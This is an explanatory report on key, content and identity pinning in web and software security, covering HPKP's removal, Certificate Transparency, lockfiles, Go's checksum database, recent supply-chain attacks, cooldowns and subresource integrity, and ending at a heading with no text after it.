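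A ransom attack requires the attacker to break into the server first, so one reader who replied to Ristić thought the fear of it was overdone. The risk still matters because site owners can usually recover from a break-in in days, while a ransom attack could keep customers away for two months.

### Why Chrome removed the header

Palmer, who had helped to write the HPKP standard, gave three reasons in October 2017 for removing it:

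1. Site owners could not reliably choose pins that would work for every visitor.
2. A mistake could make a site unusable.
3. Hostile pinning threatened even sites that did not use the feature.

The first reason is that two visitors can verify the same site through different certificate chains, because browsers trust different roots and authorities sometimes sign each other's keys. In an example Langley gave in 2011, the authority Valicert had signed GoDaddy's root so that older software would accept it. A pin on Valicert's key would work in that software but fail in newer browsers, whose chains stopped at GoDaddy.

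Few sites had taken the risk. Palmer cited Helme's scan of August 2016, which found that 375 of the million most visited sites enforced HPKP and 76 more used a trial mode that only reported failures. About 30,000 used HSTS, a simpler header that makes browsers insist on encryption. Netcraft's *HTTP Public Key Pinning* found errors at around a third of the sites that sent the HPKP header in March 2016. Adoption later reached about 3,500 of the top million sites but had fallen to about 650 by January 2020, according to Helme's *HPKP is no more*. Some of those sites may have adopted HPKP to get a better grade from Helme's popular security rating service, which for a time gave its top mark only to sites that used it. Helme received a worrying number of emails from people who had broken their sites or could not get browsers to accept their pins.

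The proposal drew several objections:

- **Too soon.** One commenter pointed out that the standard was only about two years old and that such things take 10 or 15 years to catch on. An administrator of dozens of websites or more had spent at least a year testing HPKP on personal sites before even considering it for customers.
- **Useful to a few.** Lester argued that low use was no reason to remove a feature meant for sites with unusual needs. He suggested that certificate authorities confirm that an owner understood the risk before browsers obeyed the header. Palmer replied that authorities and browser makers change their practices too independently for such a guarantee to hold.
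- **Unequal treatment.** Rick Byers, one of the engineers who had to approve the change, was uneasy that Google and a few other companies would keep their built-in pins when no one else could have any. Ryan Sleevi, another of the standard's authors, conceded the inconsistency, and blamed it on history.

In response to calls for a hard barrier, Palmer argued that enforcing pins when a browser connects was both the strength of pinning and its weakness, and that site owners had shown they did not want to risk breaking their sites. Chrome removed the pinning header in version 72, in January 2019. Mozilla disabled it in Firefox later that year because, according to Keeler (2019) in *intent to unship*, it had proved too dangerous to use. Safari and Edge had never supported it. Chrome and Firefox kept their built-in lists of pins.

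### Certificate Transparency

Chrome's engineers pointed site owners to Certificate Transparency instead. It makes it very hard to use a false certificate in secret, though an authority can still issue one. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several transparency logs, which are append-only records that anyone can search. Each log returns a signed promise to include the entry, usually within 24 hours. The browser rejects a certificate without these promises. Chrome has required this of new certificates since April 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since early 2025.

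A log combines its entries in a tree of hashes so that its operator can't delete one without being noticed. Suppose a log has eight certificates, with hashes *h₁* to *h₈*. The log hashes neighbouring pairs, so that *h₁₂* = H(*h₁*, *h₂*), then hashes pairs of the results, and continues until one hash is left, the root *R*. It signs and publishes *R*.

Anyone who holds the third certificate can check that the log contains it with only three more hashes, *h₄*, *h₁₂* and *h₅₆₇₈*:

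1. Compute *h₃* from the certificate, then *h₃₄* = H(*h₃*, *h₄*).
2. Compute *h₁₂₃₄* = H(*h₁₂*, *h₃₄*).
3. Compute H(*h₁₂₃₄*, *h₅₆₇₈*) and compare it with *R*.

The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similar check shows that the log has only grown. If the log had four entries yesterday, its root was *h₁₂₃₄*. Today the log supplies *h₅₆₇₈*, and the checker confirms that the two hash to *R*. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four certificates, today's *h₁₂₃₄* would differ from yesterday's root and the check would fail.

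A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to the victim and the other to everyone else, and each would pass these checks on its own. People who compared the signed roots they received would find two different roots for the same log size, and the signatures would prove that the operator had cheated. The design therefore needs watchers who compare roots as well as owners who read the entries. The Go programming language uses the same kind of log for its packages.

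### Stopping an attack and finding out about it

Pinning and the logs fail in different circumstances. The comparison below is between a site that pins two authorities of its choice and a site that relies on the logs.

| Event | Site with pins | Site relying on the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Another authority issues a false certificate and logs it | browsers with pins refuse it | browsers accept it until someone acts |
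| One of the two chosen authorities issues a false certificate and logs it | browsers accept it | browsers accept it until someone acts |
| The owner never checks the logs | pins still work | the owner may never know |
| Both chosen authorities go out of business | returning visitors can't get in | the owner buys a certificate elsewhere |

One commenter on Palmer's notice listed the steps that make up the delay in the right-hand column: monitoring software has to spot the certificate, the owner has to contact the authority or the browser makers, and the revocation has to reach users' browsers. Helme, though he had given up on HPKP, warned in 2017 that the last step could fail because browsers had no reliable revocation check. Another commenter doubted that anybody would watch the logs for small sites. Sleevi answered that people had already found both malicious and careless certificate issuance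 through the logs, and that monitoring tools were widely used. He also argued that blocking connections should not be the only goal.

The DigiNotar case supports both pinning and public logging. Pins protected Chrome users from the first connection, whereas with log monitoring some mail would have been read before anyone reacted. But pins revealed only one certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and could not call the list complete, because the intruder had tampered with records on DigiNotar's own servers. If browsers had required public logging, any false certificate they accepted would have had to carry promises to record it from logs outside the intruder's control.

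Site owners can also publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Authorities must check it before issuing a certificate, but browsers don't check it, so it restrains honest authorities but not one that an intruder controls.

### Pins in mobile apps

Pinning survived in mobile apps, where developers can ship pins inside the program. Android and iOS both let developers declare pins in an app's configuration, and Android accepts an expiry date after which the app stops enforcing them. An app's developer often runs the server too, so one team can plan a key change at both ends. But users who have not installed the latest version keep the old pins, and few developers can update their users as quickly as Google updates Chrome. Google advises Android developers against pinning for this reason. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security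 advice for programmers, once told developers in *Certificate and Public Key Pinning* (2013) that they "should probably pin all the time". The document's later text notes that two key recommendations from an essay behind that advice have since been adopted.

Shorter certificate lifetimes make careless pinning fail sooner. In April 2025, browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate in stages. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. An app that pins the whole certificate breaks at every renewal, which could happen about once a year under the 398-day limit and will happen at least seven times a year under the 47-day limit. An app that pins the site's public key keeps working only if each new certificate reuses that key. Helme objected to this reuse in 2017. He wanted servers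 to generate a new key at every renewal, and thought that most people who pinned a key would keep it too long.

Pinning an authority's key avoids the renewal problem, but authorities change too. Yahoo had to update its pins in Chrome in 2017, when the authority DigiCert was taking over Symantec's certificate business. Sleevi said the pins might otherwise have broken.

In a post on Chrome's security, Google (2023) judged pinning "rarely worth the risks" in general, but kept it for sensitive connections in which one organisation runs both the client and the server, such as software updates. The firm and the courier are separate organisations, so if the firm's agent pins the key of the courier's booking tool, the courier can replace the key without knowing that the firm depends on it. In 2011, Langley warned outsiders not to pin Google's certificates because Google would eventually change something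 and break things for their users.

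## What do dependency lockfiles protect, and what do they lock in?

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. A package manager downloads them from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Browsers gave up key pinning partly because websites have to change their keys, but content pins suit packages well because a published version, such as 2.4.1, should never change. A lockfile lists these pins, recording the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package a program uses, including the packages that its packages use.

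### One entry and one install

Suppose the firm's delivery program uses an invented npm package called courier-client. The developers write the requirement ^2.4.0 in a file called package.json, which means any version from 2.4.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. After the first install, npm's lockfile contains an entry like this one, with the address and hash shortened:

```
"node_modules/courier-client": {
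  "version": "2.4.1",
  "resolved": "(npm registry)/courier-client-2.4.1.tgz",
  "integrity": "sha512-q3Xv...7A=="
}
```

1. On the first install, npm asks the registry which versions exist and picks the newest one in the range, 2.4.1. It does the same for every package that courier-client requires, and for the packages those require.
2. It downloads each file, checks it against the hash the registry gives for that version, and writes the entry.
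3. On the next machine, npm reads the entry, skips the choice of version and downloads the file from the recorded address.
4. It computes the file's SHA-512 hash and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, npm stops with an error.

The first install is trust on first use. The registry supplies both the file and the hash, so a match shows only that the file arrived intact. The lockfile then ensures every later machine gets the same file, whether or not it is safe.

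A lockfile's protection depends on which command people run. HeroDevs' *The Axios Compromise* recommends "npm ci" for automatic builds because it installs exactly what the lockfile lists and fails if the lockfile and package.json disagree. When they disagree, "npm install" can choose versions again. Deleting the lockfile and generating a new one also installs the newest version in every range.

### Ranges, versions, tags and hashes

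Developers use "pinned" to mean several different things. The table shows what happens under each meaning when a new release comes out and when the content behind an existing name changes.

| What the project records | Example | The publisher releases 2.4.2 | Someone changes what the existing name refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version range | ^2.4.0 | accepts it at the next resolution | accepts |
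| Exact version | 2.4.1 | ignores it | accepts, if the registry allows the change |
| Movable tag | v2 | accepts it once the publisher moves the tag | accepts |
| Content hash | sha512-q3Xv...7A== | ignores it | rejects |

Recording an exact version fixes what gets installed only if the registry prevents changes to that release. A PyPI release can consist of several files, such as one for each operating system. Until July 2026, someone with a project's publishing credentials could add a file to a release that was years old, and a program that had recorded only the version number might have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no case of anyone abusing this gap. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't produce a lockfile, because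 it lists versions without hashes.

Tags come from Git, the system most programmers use to store the history of their code. Git identifies each saved state of a project, called a commit, by a hash. A tag is a readable label, such as v2, that the project's owner can move from one commit to another.

In March 2025 an attacker moved the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects ran in GitHub's automation service, to a malicious commit that copied the projects' secrets into build logs. Projects that referred to the component by tag ran the malicious code the next time their automation started, although they had changed nothing. Projects that referred to an earlier commit by its hash kept running the old code. A project that updated its hash to the newest commit during the attack would have pinned the malicious one.

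PyPI recommends commit hashes over tags for this reason. But pinning to a hash also stops automatic fixes, as some GitHub users found after GitHub changed its key in 2023. A commit hash pins only the component's own files. If the component downloads another program while it runs, that program can still change. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, have the same gap. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes one that could turn malicious after review because its script had an unpinned dependency.

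### One first use for every Go programmer

The programming language Go keeps its hashes in a file called go.sum. When the go command first downloads a version of a module, Go's term for a unit of published code, it adds the SHA-256 hash to the file. Hockman (2019), writing for the Go team in *Module Mirror and Checksum Database Launched*, explained that go.sum on its own is trust on first use, because nobody compares one user's lines with anyone else's. If a dishonest server sent the firm an altered module and everyone else the real one, the firm's go.sum would record the altered copy's hash, and nothing would reveal the difference.

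Since version 1.13, in 2019, Go has by default checked new hashes against a public checksum database. Cox and Valsorda (2019), who proposed it, described it as in effect a single go.sum file for all public modules. The database is a transparency log of the same kind as those for website certificates. When the firm adds a module:

1. The go command downloads the module and computes its hash.
2. If go.sum has no line for that version, the command asks the database for the recorded hash and the log's signed root.
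3. It checks that the log contains the entry and has only grown since the last check.
4. It compares the two hashes. If they match, it adds the line to go.sum, and if they don't, it refuses the module.

The database records a version's hash the first time anyone uses that version. This is still trust on first use, but the first use happens once for everyone, so an attacker can no longer give the firm a different copy of a module from everyone else's. Valsorda points out in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules* that authors can also compare the database's hash with their own code, which gives security comparable to signing without having to manage keys. But if the first copy was malicious, every Go programmer who downloads that version gets the same malicious copy.

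### The backdoored copy of BoltDB

BoltDB is a widely used Go database module at the GitHub address boltdb/bolt. In 2021 someone published a look-alike at boltdb-go/bolt. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, a report for the security company Socket, reconstructed what happened:

- The attacker published version 1.3.1 of the look-alike with a backdoor that let them run commands on any machine using it.
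- In November 2021 Google's module mirror, the server from which the go command downloads by default, stored a copy.
- The attacker then moved the version's Git tag to clean code. Anyone who inspected the project on GitHub saw nothing wrong, while the go command kept downloading the backdoored copy from the mirror.
- On 4 February 2025, when Socket published its findings, the mirror was still serving the backdoored copy.
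- The next day the Go vulnerability database's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed every version of the module as malicious. By 7 February Google had removed it from the mirror and GitHub, as a company spokesperson told TechRadar for *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*.

Boychenko mentions that 8,367 packages depend on the genuine BoltDB module, which shows why an attacker would imitate its name. Those packages were not victims, and Boychenko gives no count of people who installed the imitation.

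Boychenko described the attack as an abuse of the mirror's permanent storage. Valsorda thinks the weak point was GitHub's website, which shows whatever the tag currently refers to and isn't tied to the hash that Go checks. Reviewers were reading different code from what their programs ran. Valsorda recommends reading the copy that the go command downloads, and suggests adding a line to a coding agent's instructions telling it to do the same.

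Valsorda's reading seems the better one. If the go command had accepted the clean code after the attacker moved the tag, it would also accept malicious code when an attacker moved an honest module's tag. Like any content pin, the checksum database rejects both changes, so a module's author has to publish a correction under a new version number. In this case, the rule kept the backdoored copy as the accepted version for more than three years.

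Removing the module from the mirror stopped new downloads but didn't affect machines that already had a copy, where go.sum would still match. Their owners had to learn of the problem from the vulnerability database and remove the module themselves.

### Why pinning direct dependencies did little on npm

Some developers replace the version ranges in package.json with exact versions, which pins their direct dependencies but not the packages those depend on. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested this practice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub projects that used npm.

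They took each project as it stood in September 2022 and made a copy with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version its range allowed. Using an undocumented npm option that ignores releases after a chosen date, they worked out which packages npm would have installed for the original and the copy on five dates over the following year. They then counted floating dependencies, which accept new releases automatically and so could let in a malicious update.

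The original projects had 432 floating dependencies on average, and the pinned copies had 428. One reason the difference is so small is that developers choose only a small part of what they install. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 indirect ones, whose version ranges other people wrote.

The other reason is the way npm handles conflicts. Suppose a program uses library A, and another of its packages requires A 1.3.0 or later. If the program accepts ^1.2.0, npm can install one recent copy for both, but if the program pins A to 1.2.0, npm has to install two copies. Each copy may bring its own dependencies with further version ranges, so pinning can add more ranges than it removes.

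He and colleagues estimated the combined effect with a regression. Let *F* be the number of floating dependencies and *S* the total number of packages the project installs. For a project of a given size, pinning changes ln(*F* + 1) by

−0.519 + 0.084 ln *S*.

The expression is about −0.19 at 50 packages, or roughly 17% fewer floating dependencies, and about +0.12 at 2,000, or 13% more. The sign changes at *S* = 498 in the paper's calculation (about 480 with the rounded coefficients above), and 26% of the GitHub projects were larger than that. The pinned copies also had more packages with known vulnerabilities, 2.7 on average against 2.1 in the originals, because nobody updated them during the simulated year. A developer who kept the pins up to date would do better.

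The paper's title is broader than this finding. The simulation counted ways for an attack to enter, not actual attacks, and it didn't test lockfiles, which also fix the versions of indirect dependencies. Other package managers that can't install two versions of a package side by side would not show the reversal. He and colleagues recommend that application developers commit a lockfile, or store it with the program's code, and found that 44% of the GitHub projects did. But npm ignores a package's lockfile when somebody else installs that package, so library developers can't pass their pins on to users.

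He and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the maintainers of a few important packages pinned their dependencies, reviewed every update and adopted the safe ones promptly. The simulation used a network of about 1.6 million npm packages, and each attack compromised one package chosen at random from the 1,000 with the widest reach. With no defence, an attack affected 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. The researchers then applied the defence to packages that had many downloads and were on many dependency paths.

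| Defended packages | Reduction if each pins its direct dependencies | Reduction if each also passes on pins for indirect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

Coordinated pinning helps because blocking a malicious update at one of these packages keeps it from reaching the many programs that depend on that package. Achieving the results in the right-hand column would require npm to let a package impose its lockfile on its users. The results in both columns are upper limits on what such a team could achieve, because they depend on the reviewers recognising every malicious update and approving every good one immediately.

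### Who escaped the attacks of 2026

In March 2026 attackers broke into LiteLLM, a popular Python package that connects programs to language models. According to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, LiteLLM's automatic build ran Trivy, a security scanner, without pinning its version. Attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March and used it to steal LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token. On 24 March they used the token to publish two versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and keys. One of them ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

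PyPI blocked LiteLLM 2 hours and 32 minutes after the first malicious upload. By then the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's staff compared this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period, and concluded that 40–50% of installs fetched the latest version. The estimate is rough because it assumes that downloads are spread evenly over the week, but it suggests that about half of LiteLLM's installs were safe because they were set to use an older version.

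An application without a lockfile could also install the malware through another package, even if it didn't list LiteLLM as a dependency. Willison reported that the data analyst Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Libraries usually accept a range of versions so that they can work together.

A week later an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for fetching data from the web that is downloaded about 100 million times a week. The attacker published two versions that each added a dependency containing malware. They were available for about three hours, and Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* cites a security company that saw more than 12,000 projects contact the attacker's server. Socket judged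 that projects were probably protected if their lockfile already listed an earlier version of axios and their installs respected the lockfile. It warned that common assumptions about this protection fail for the npx command, which downloads and runs a package by name.

A lockfile created or refreshed during those three hours had the opposite effect. It recorded the malicious version and its correct hash, so every colleague who installed from it requested the same version. Automatic updating makes this more likely. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, checks daily in 56% of the schedules counted in a 2023 study, and that other automation merged 8% of its proposals.

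When a registry deletes a bad version, installs from a lockfile that pins it normally fail, which at least alerts someone. But Xygeni reported that the malicious LiteLLM files remained on PyPI's download servers after PyPI had deleted the versions from its index. Some lockfiles record the direct address of each file, so installs from them could have kept fetching the malware.

A lockfile entry for a malicious package can still be useful as evidence. The malware in the axios attack replaced its own description with a clean one labelled 4.2.0. According to Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack*, the only clue left in the project was the lockfile, which still listed 4.2.1.

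### Tampering with the lockfile

A lockfile is a text file that contributors can edit. Suppose a stranger offers the firm a small fix to its delivery program, and the proposed change also edits the lockfile entry for courier-client. It leaves the version at 2.4.1 but replaces the address with one the stranger controls and the hash with that of a malicious file. The version still satisfies ^2.4.0, and the downloaded file matches the recorded hash, so npm's hash check passes. The hash only protects against people who can't change the lockfile.

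Code reviewers can easily miss this because lockfiles are long and dull. When Willison locked two Python programs with pip's new lock command in April 2026, the result was 519 lines long. GitHub also hides changes to npm's lockfile by default, so a reviewer has to click to see them. The reviewer would then have to notice that an address and a hash had changed, and hashes look random even when they are correct. Software can more reliably check that each address belongs to the expected registry and that each hash matches the one the registry lists for that version.

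Go's design makes the same trick harder. A go.sum line contains a hash but no download address, so a stranger who alters the hash only makes the build fail. To make the go command download from elsewhere, the stranger would have to edit go.mod, a short file where people list their dependencies and which reviewers are more likely to read.

A stranger could also leave the address alone and change the entry to a genuine release that is malicious or has a known vulnerability. Recent versions of pnpm, another package manager for npm packages, offer partial protection. If the project sets a minimum release age, pnpm checks the lockfile's versions against it at each install and stops if one is too new.

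### Pinning the way a package is published

A package manager can also check how a release was published. Many projects publish through an automatic build that attaches provenance, a signed record of which workflow built the package and from which code. An attacker with a stolen password would usually upload by hand, without provenance. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional rule that applies trust on first use to publishing methods. It refuses a release that has weaker evidence of how it was published than an earlier release of the same package.

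In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested the rule with the version of pnpm current early that year. The rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of one harmless release of semver, a package that compares version numbers. Semver's maintainers had fixed a vulnerability in 2023 and published the fix for an older version line by hand. Because newer releases had provenance and this one did not, pnpm reported it as a possible takeover. Of the 4,516 public projects that had switched the rule on, 994 had added an exception for that release.

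Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, which produced 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of them. The attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those by adding evidence, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists and not which project it names. In the axios attack, the malicious release on the older version line looked just like the maintainers' previous one, since both came from the same account without provenance.

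Neither stronger evidence nor identity pins help when the attacker controls the project's own build. In August 2026 attackers published ten malicious versions of an npm tool that generates code for web applications, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Underhill (2026) reported in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* that earlier that month attackers had used one compromised GitHub account to spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages.

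### Waiting before accepting a release

A lockfile fixes which package versions a project installs until someone updates the lockfile. A waiting period, or cooldown, limits which versions an update can install. The package manager ignores releases younger than a set age and picks the newest of the rest, which gives others time to find any malware before the project uses it.

In the attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than two and a half days. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining one is unknown.

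These numbers come from discovered attacks on established packages with many users. Malware in obscure packages can last much longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign running since August 2023. A seven-day wait would not have protected most of their victims, or anyone who installed the fake BoltDB in its second year. In a 2020 study cited by He and colleagues, malicious packages survived for 209 days on average. Waiting protects against the sudden hijacking of a popular package but does little against a look-alike that nobody examines.

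Waiting also protects users only if somebody examines the new release in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If all users waited a week, reports like these might come later. Security researchers, however, scan new packages without waiting for victims. In an attack on the package telnyx a few days after LiteLLM, reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic block. The block took 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than for LiteLLM. Two cases are too few to show how well detection would work if nearly everyone waited, and an attacker could write malware that stays inactive for the first week.

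The main drawback of a waiting period is that it also delays repairs. On 29 April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a package that generates identifiers, released repairs for a vulnerability in three older version lines. A project with a seven-day wait and no exceptions would have stayed vulnerable until 6 May, while attackers could study the published repair to find the flaw. Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, skip the wait by default for security updates, and PyPI advises developers who use waiting periods to also scan for known vulnerabilities. The exception works only if someone has labelled the release as a security repair, so a fix that the maintainer doesn't announce is delayed like any other release.

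Package managers quickly added settings that delay installing new releases. According to Willison's list, pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, and npm and pip had one by February 2026. Version 11 of pnpm waits one day by default but still installs a newer release if no older one fits the requirement, so projects that want a strict wait must configure it themselves.

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, a month after the axios attack. Nearly two-thirds of the settings were for seven days. Of the 75 projects that adopted a waiting period purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from a tool that checks configuration files.

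## When does subresource integrity work?

A lockfile's hashes take effect when someone installs a program, but a web page has no install step. The visitor's browser fetches the page's scripts as the page loads, often from servers that the site's owner doesn't run. Sites often load common libraries from a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that stores files for many sites. Anyone who can alter a file there can run code in every page that loads it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it only shows that the browser reached the right server. Subresource integrity lets the page's author pin the content of the file itself.

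### One tag, two loads

Suppose the firm's website shows customers where their parcels are, using an invented script that the courier hosts. The firm's developer downloads version 3.2.0, reads it, computes its SHA-384 hash and writes this tag into the page, with the address and hash shortened:

```
<script src="(courier's server)/parcel-map-3.2.0.js"
        integrity="sha384-Vq7c...m0Tz"
        crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
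```

When a customer opens the page, the browser downloads the script and hashes it before running it. Normally the hash is Vq7c...m0Tz, and the map appears.

If an intruder breaks into the courier's server and adds a line that copies whatever customers type into the page, the script's address stays the same and the connection is still encrypted, but the hash changes. The browser discards the file and reports a network error, so the intruder's code never runs and the customer sees the page without a map. The browser would do the same if the courier had only corrected a spelling mistake. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), the current draft from the main standards body for the web, suggests that the page could respond to the error by loading a copy from another server that the page's author trusts. The page's author can also list several hashes, and the browser accepts a file that matches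 any of them.

The crossorigin setting makes the browser check whether the server hosting the file allows other sites to read it. Without this requirement, a hostile page could use hash matching to guess private data. It could request a visitor's account details from another site, supply the hash of a likely response, and see whether the load succeeded.

### The author vouches for the first copy

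Subresource integrity protects a customer's first visit as well as later ones, because the developer sets the hash before any customer arrives. Under trust on first use, the browser would accept whatever script it received first. The hash comes with the page, so the browser doesn't have to remember anything. If the developer pins the wrong file, the mistake lasts only until the developer edits the tag, whereas some Smashing Magazine readers had the site's old key pins in their browsers for up to a year.

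Like the hashes in a lockfile, the hash in the tag does not protect against someone who can edit it, such as an intruder on the firm's own server. W3C also warns that if the page is sent unencrypted, someone on the network can alter or remove the hash.

Subresource integrity also depends on where the developer gets the hash. Helme, in *Integrity policy monitoring and enforcing the use of SRI*, credits the major CDN providers with helping to spread the use of SRI. But a developer who copies a ready-made tag from a CDN gets the file and its hash from the same source, as in a first npm install, and so trusts the CDN on first use on behalf of every visitor.

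### How many sites use it

Web Almanac's *Security*, a chapter of a yearly survey of the web, found subresource integrity on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in 2025, about 2.5 percentage points more than in 2024. The median share of scripts these pages check was 3.23% in 2024, about one in 31, and slightly lower in 2025. (This median must cover only pages that use the feature, since the median across all pages would be zero.) A malicious script that a page doesn't check would still run.

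Much of this use probably reflects the choices of a few large providers. One Google server supplied 34.7% of the protected scripts on desktop pages in 2025. Shopify, which hosts online shops, supplied 22% in 2022 but had dropped off the list of top hosts by 2024, after it moved its hashes to a different browser feature.

The main obstacle to subresource integrity is that scripts change. An outside provider can update a script at any time, and the page breaks unless its author changes the hash at the same moment. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a study that visited tens of thousands of sites daily and found that only 11% of script addresses were static and only 3% had static content.

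The 3% figure probably understates how many scripts could have hashes, because a site that hosts its own scripts can recompute the hash whenever it changes a script. But some sites release their pages and scripts separately, so a page can briefly contain an outdated hash.

A newer header, Integrity-Policy, lets a site tell browsers to block any script that has no hash. Chrome already supported it when Mozilla's *Intent to prototype and ship* announced support in Firefox in July 2025. MDN's *Subresource Integrity*, a guide for web developers, describes a trial mode that only reports which scripts the browser would have blocked. The header doesn't check whether anyone read a script before hashing it.

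### The polyfill.io compromise

A polyfill is code that supplies a feature an older browser lacks. The service polyfill.io used the details in each browser's request to generate a script containing the polyfills that browser needed. In February 2024 a Chinese company bought the service's domain and its GitHub account. On 25 June, *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024), by the security company Sansec, reported that the domain was injecting malware into sites that used it. The service's users included the academic library JSTOR and the World Economic Forum.

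The new owners controlled the real domain, so browsers connected to it without warning. Some sites only allow scripts from a list of approved servers, but a site that used polyfill.io would have had it on the list.

The malware sent phone users to a sports betting site. WA SOC's *JavaScript Polyfill Supply Chain Attack* (2024), a Western Australian government advisory, explains that the server added the malicious code only for certain devices and browsers at certain hours. The sample that Sansec published then narrowed the targets further. It ignored anyone who seemed to be logged in as an administrator. It also ignored desktop computers, so a site owner who checked the page from an office computer would have seen nothing wrong. It targeted phone users who had followed a link from another site, but only a random 10–20% of most other phone users, depending on the hour.

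Polyfill.io sent different scripts to different browsers, so no single hash could have covered its normal output. If the firm's developer had pinned the script sent to an up-to-date desktop browser, the browser on a customer's old phone would have received a different script and refused it, and the customer would have lost the polyfills the phone needed. Listing several hashes would not have solved this, because the developer would have needed one for every script the service might generate, including scripts for browsers that didn't exist yet.

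Willison (2024) attributes the hosted service's popularity to this tailoring, which is hard for a site to reproduce. A site could instead have served every browser one file with all the polyfills it needed, though modern browsers would then have received code they didn't use. With that file's hash in the page, each visitor's browser would have accepted only the bytes the developer had checked, so the attackers could not have singled out phone users. The service's original author recommended that sites remove the service altogether, since modern browsers no longer needed it.

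Two days after Sansec's report, the company that had registered the domain put it on hold, which ended the immediate danger.

### When a content pin is usable

The parcel map and polyfill.io differ in whether their bytes are stable, meaning the same for every recipient and unchanged until somebody updates the pin. A content pin is useful only if the bytes are stable and whoever sets the hash has looked at them.

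| Script | Are the bytes stable? | Has the author looked at them? | Effect of a hash in the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release of a library, read before use | yes | yes | blocks later tampering |
| The same release, with the tag copied from the CDN | yes | no | blocks later tampering but keeps any malicious code already there |
| A visitor-statistics script that its provider updates without notice | no, they change over time | only the old version | blocks the script after the next update |
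| A polyfill.io script | no, they differ between browsers | only one variant | blocks the script for some visitors immediately |

Many of the web pages that agents read also lack stable bytes.

LiMS, a system built by So and colleagues, checks scripts that change too often to hash. A site's administrator writes rules about a script's expected properties, such as its structure, the location of its provider's servers, or the other scripts it loads. A small program in the visitor's browser intercepts each request and asks the site's server whether the script has passed. If it has failed, the program blocks it for every visitor. In simulated deployments on 450 sites, LiMS added hundreds of milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to reloads.

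With LiMS, the site's server checks its own copy of the script while the browser downloads another, so a service like polyfill.io could send clean code to the server and malicious code to the browser. LiMS can imitate a visitor's request, but it might still miss malware that chooses its targets by hour and device. The browser program also stops all blocking if it repeatedly fails to reach the site's server.

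### Pinning the publisher's key instead

Signature-based integrity replaces the hash in the tag with the publisher's public key, so it is an identity pin. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a draft from a group that develops early proposals for web standards, sets out the check. If the firm pinned the courier's key, it would work as follows:

1. The courier's server sends the script together with the script's hash, a signature that covers that hash, and the courier's public key.
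2. The browser uses the enclosed key to verify the signature.
3. It compares the enclosed key with the one in the page's tag. Without this step, an attacker could sign a malicious script and enclose their own key.
4. It hashes the script, compares the result with the signed hash, and runs the script if they match.

The courier can now release a new version without the firm editing its page, and a CDN that delivers the script can't alter it.

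Chrome and Edge have supported this check since version 141, released in autumn 2025, according to Web Platform DX's *Signature-based resource integrity*. Firefox and Safari did not support it as of March 2026. When Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) proposed the release, the team behind Safari's engine backed the idea and Mozilla had not taken a position. West (2025), a Google engineer who edits the signature draft, began moving it into the main web standards in October 2025, but W3C's March 2026 draft still listed only hashes.

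Browsers ignore any algorithm they don't recognise, and under W3C's rules a tag with no recognised algorithm counts as having no pin at all. The contents of the tag therefore have different effects in different browsers:

| The tag contains | Chrome and Edge | Firefox and Safari |
|---|---|---|
| a hash | check the hash | check the hash |
| a public key | check the signature | run the script unchecked |
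| both | require both to match | check only the hash |

Including both protects everyone, but it brings back the need to edit the page at every release.

### If the publisher or its key is compromised

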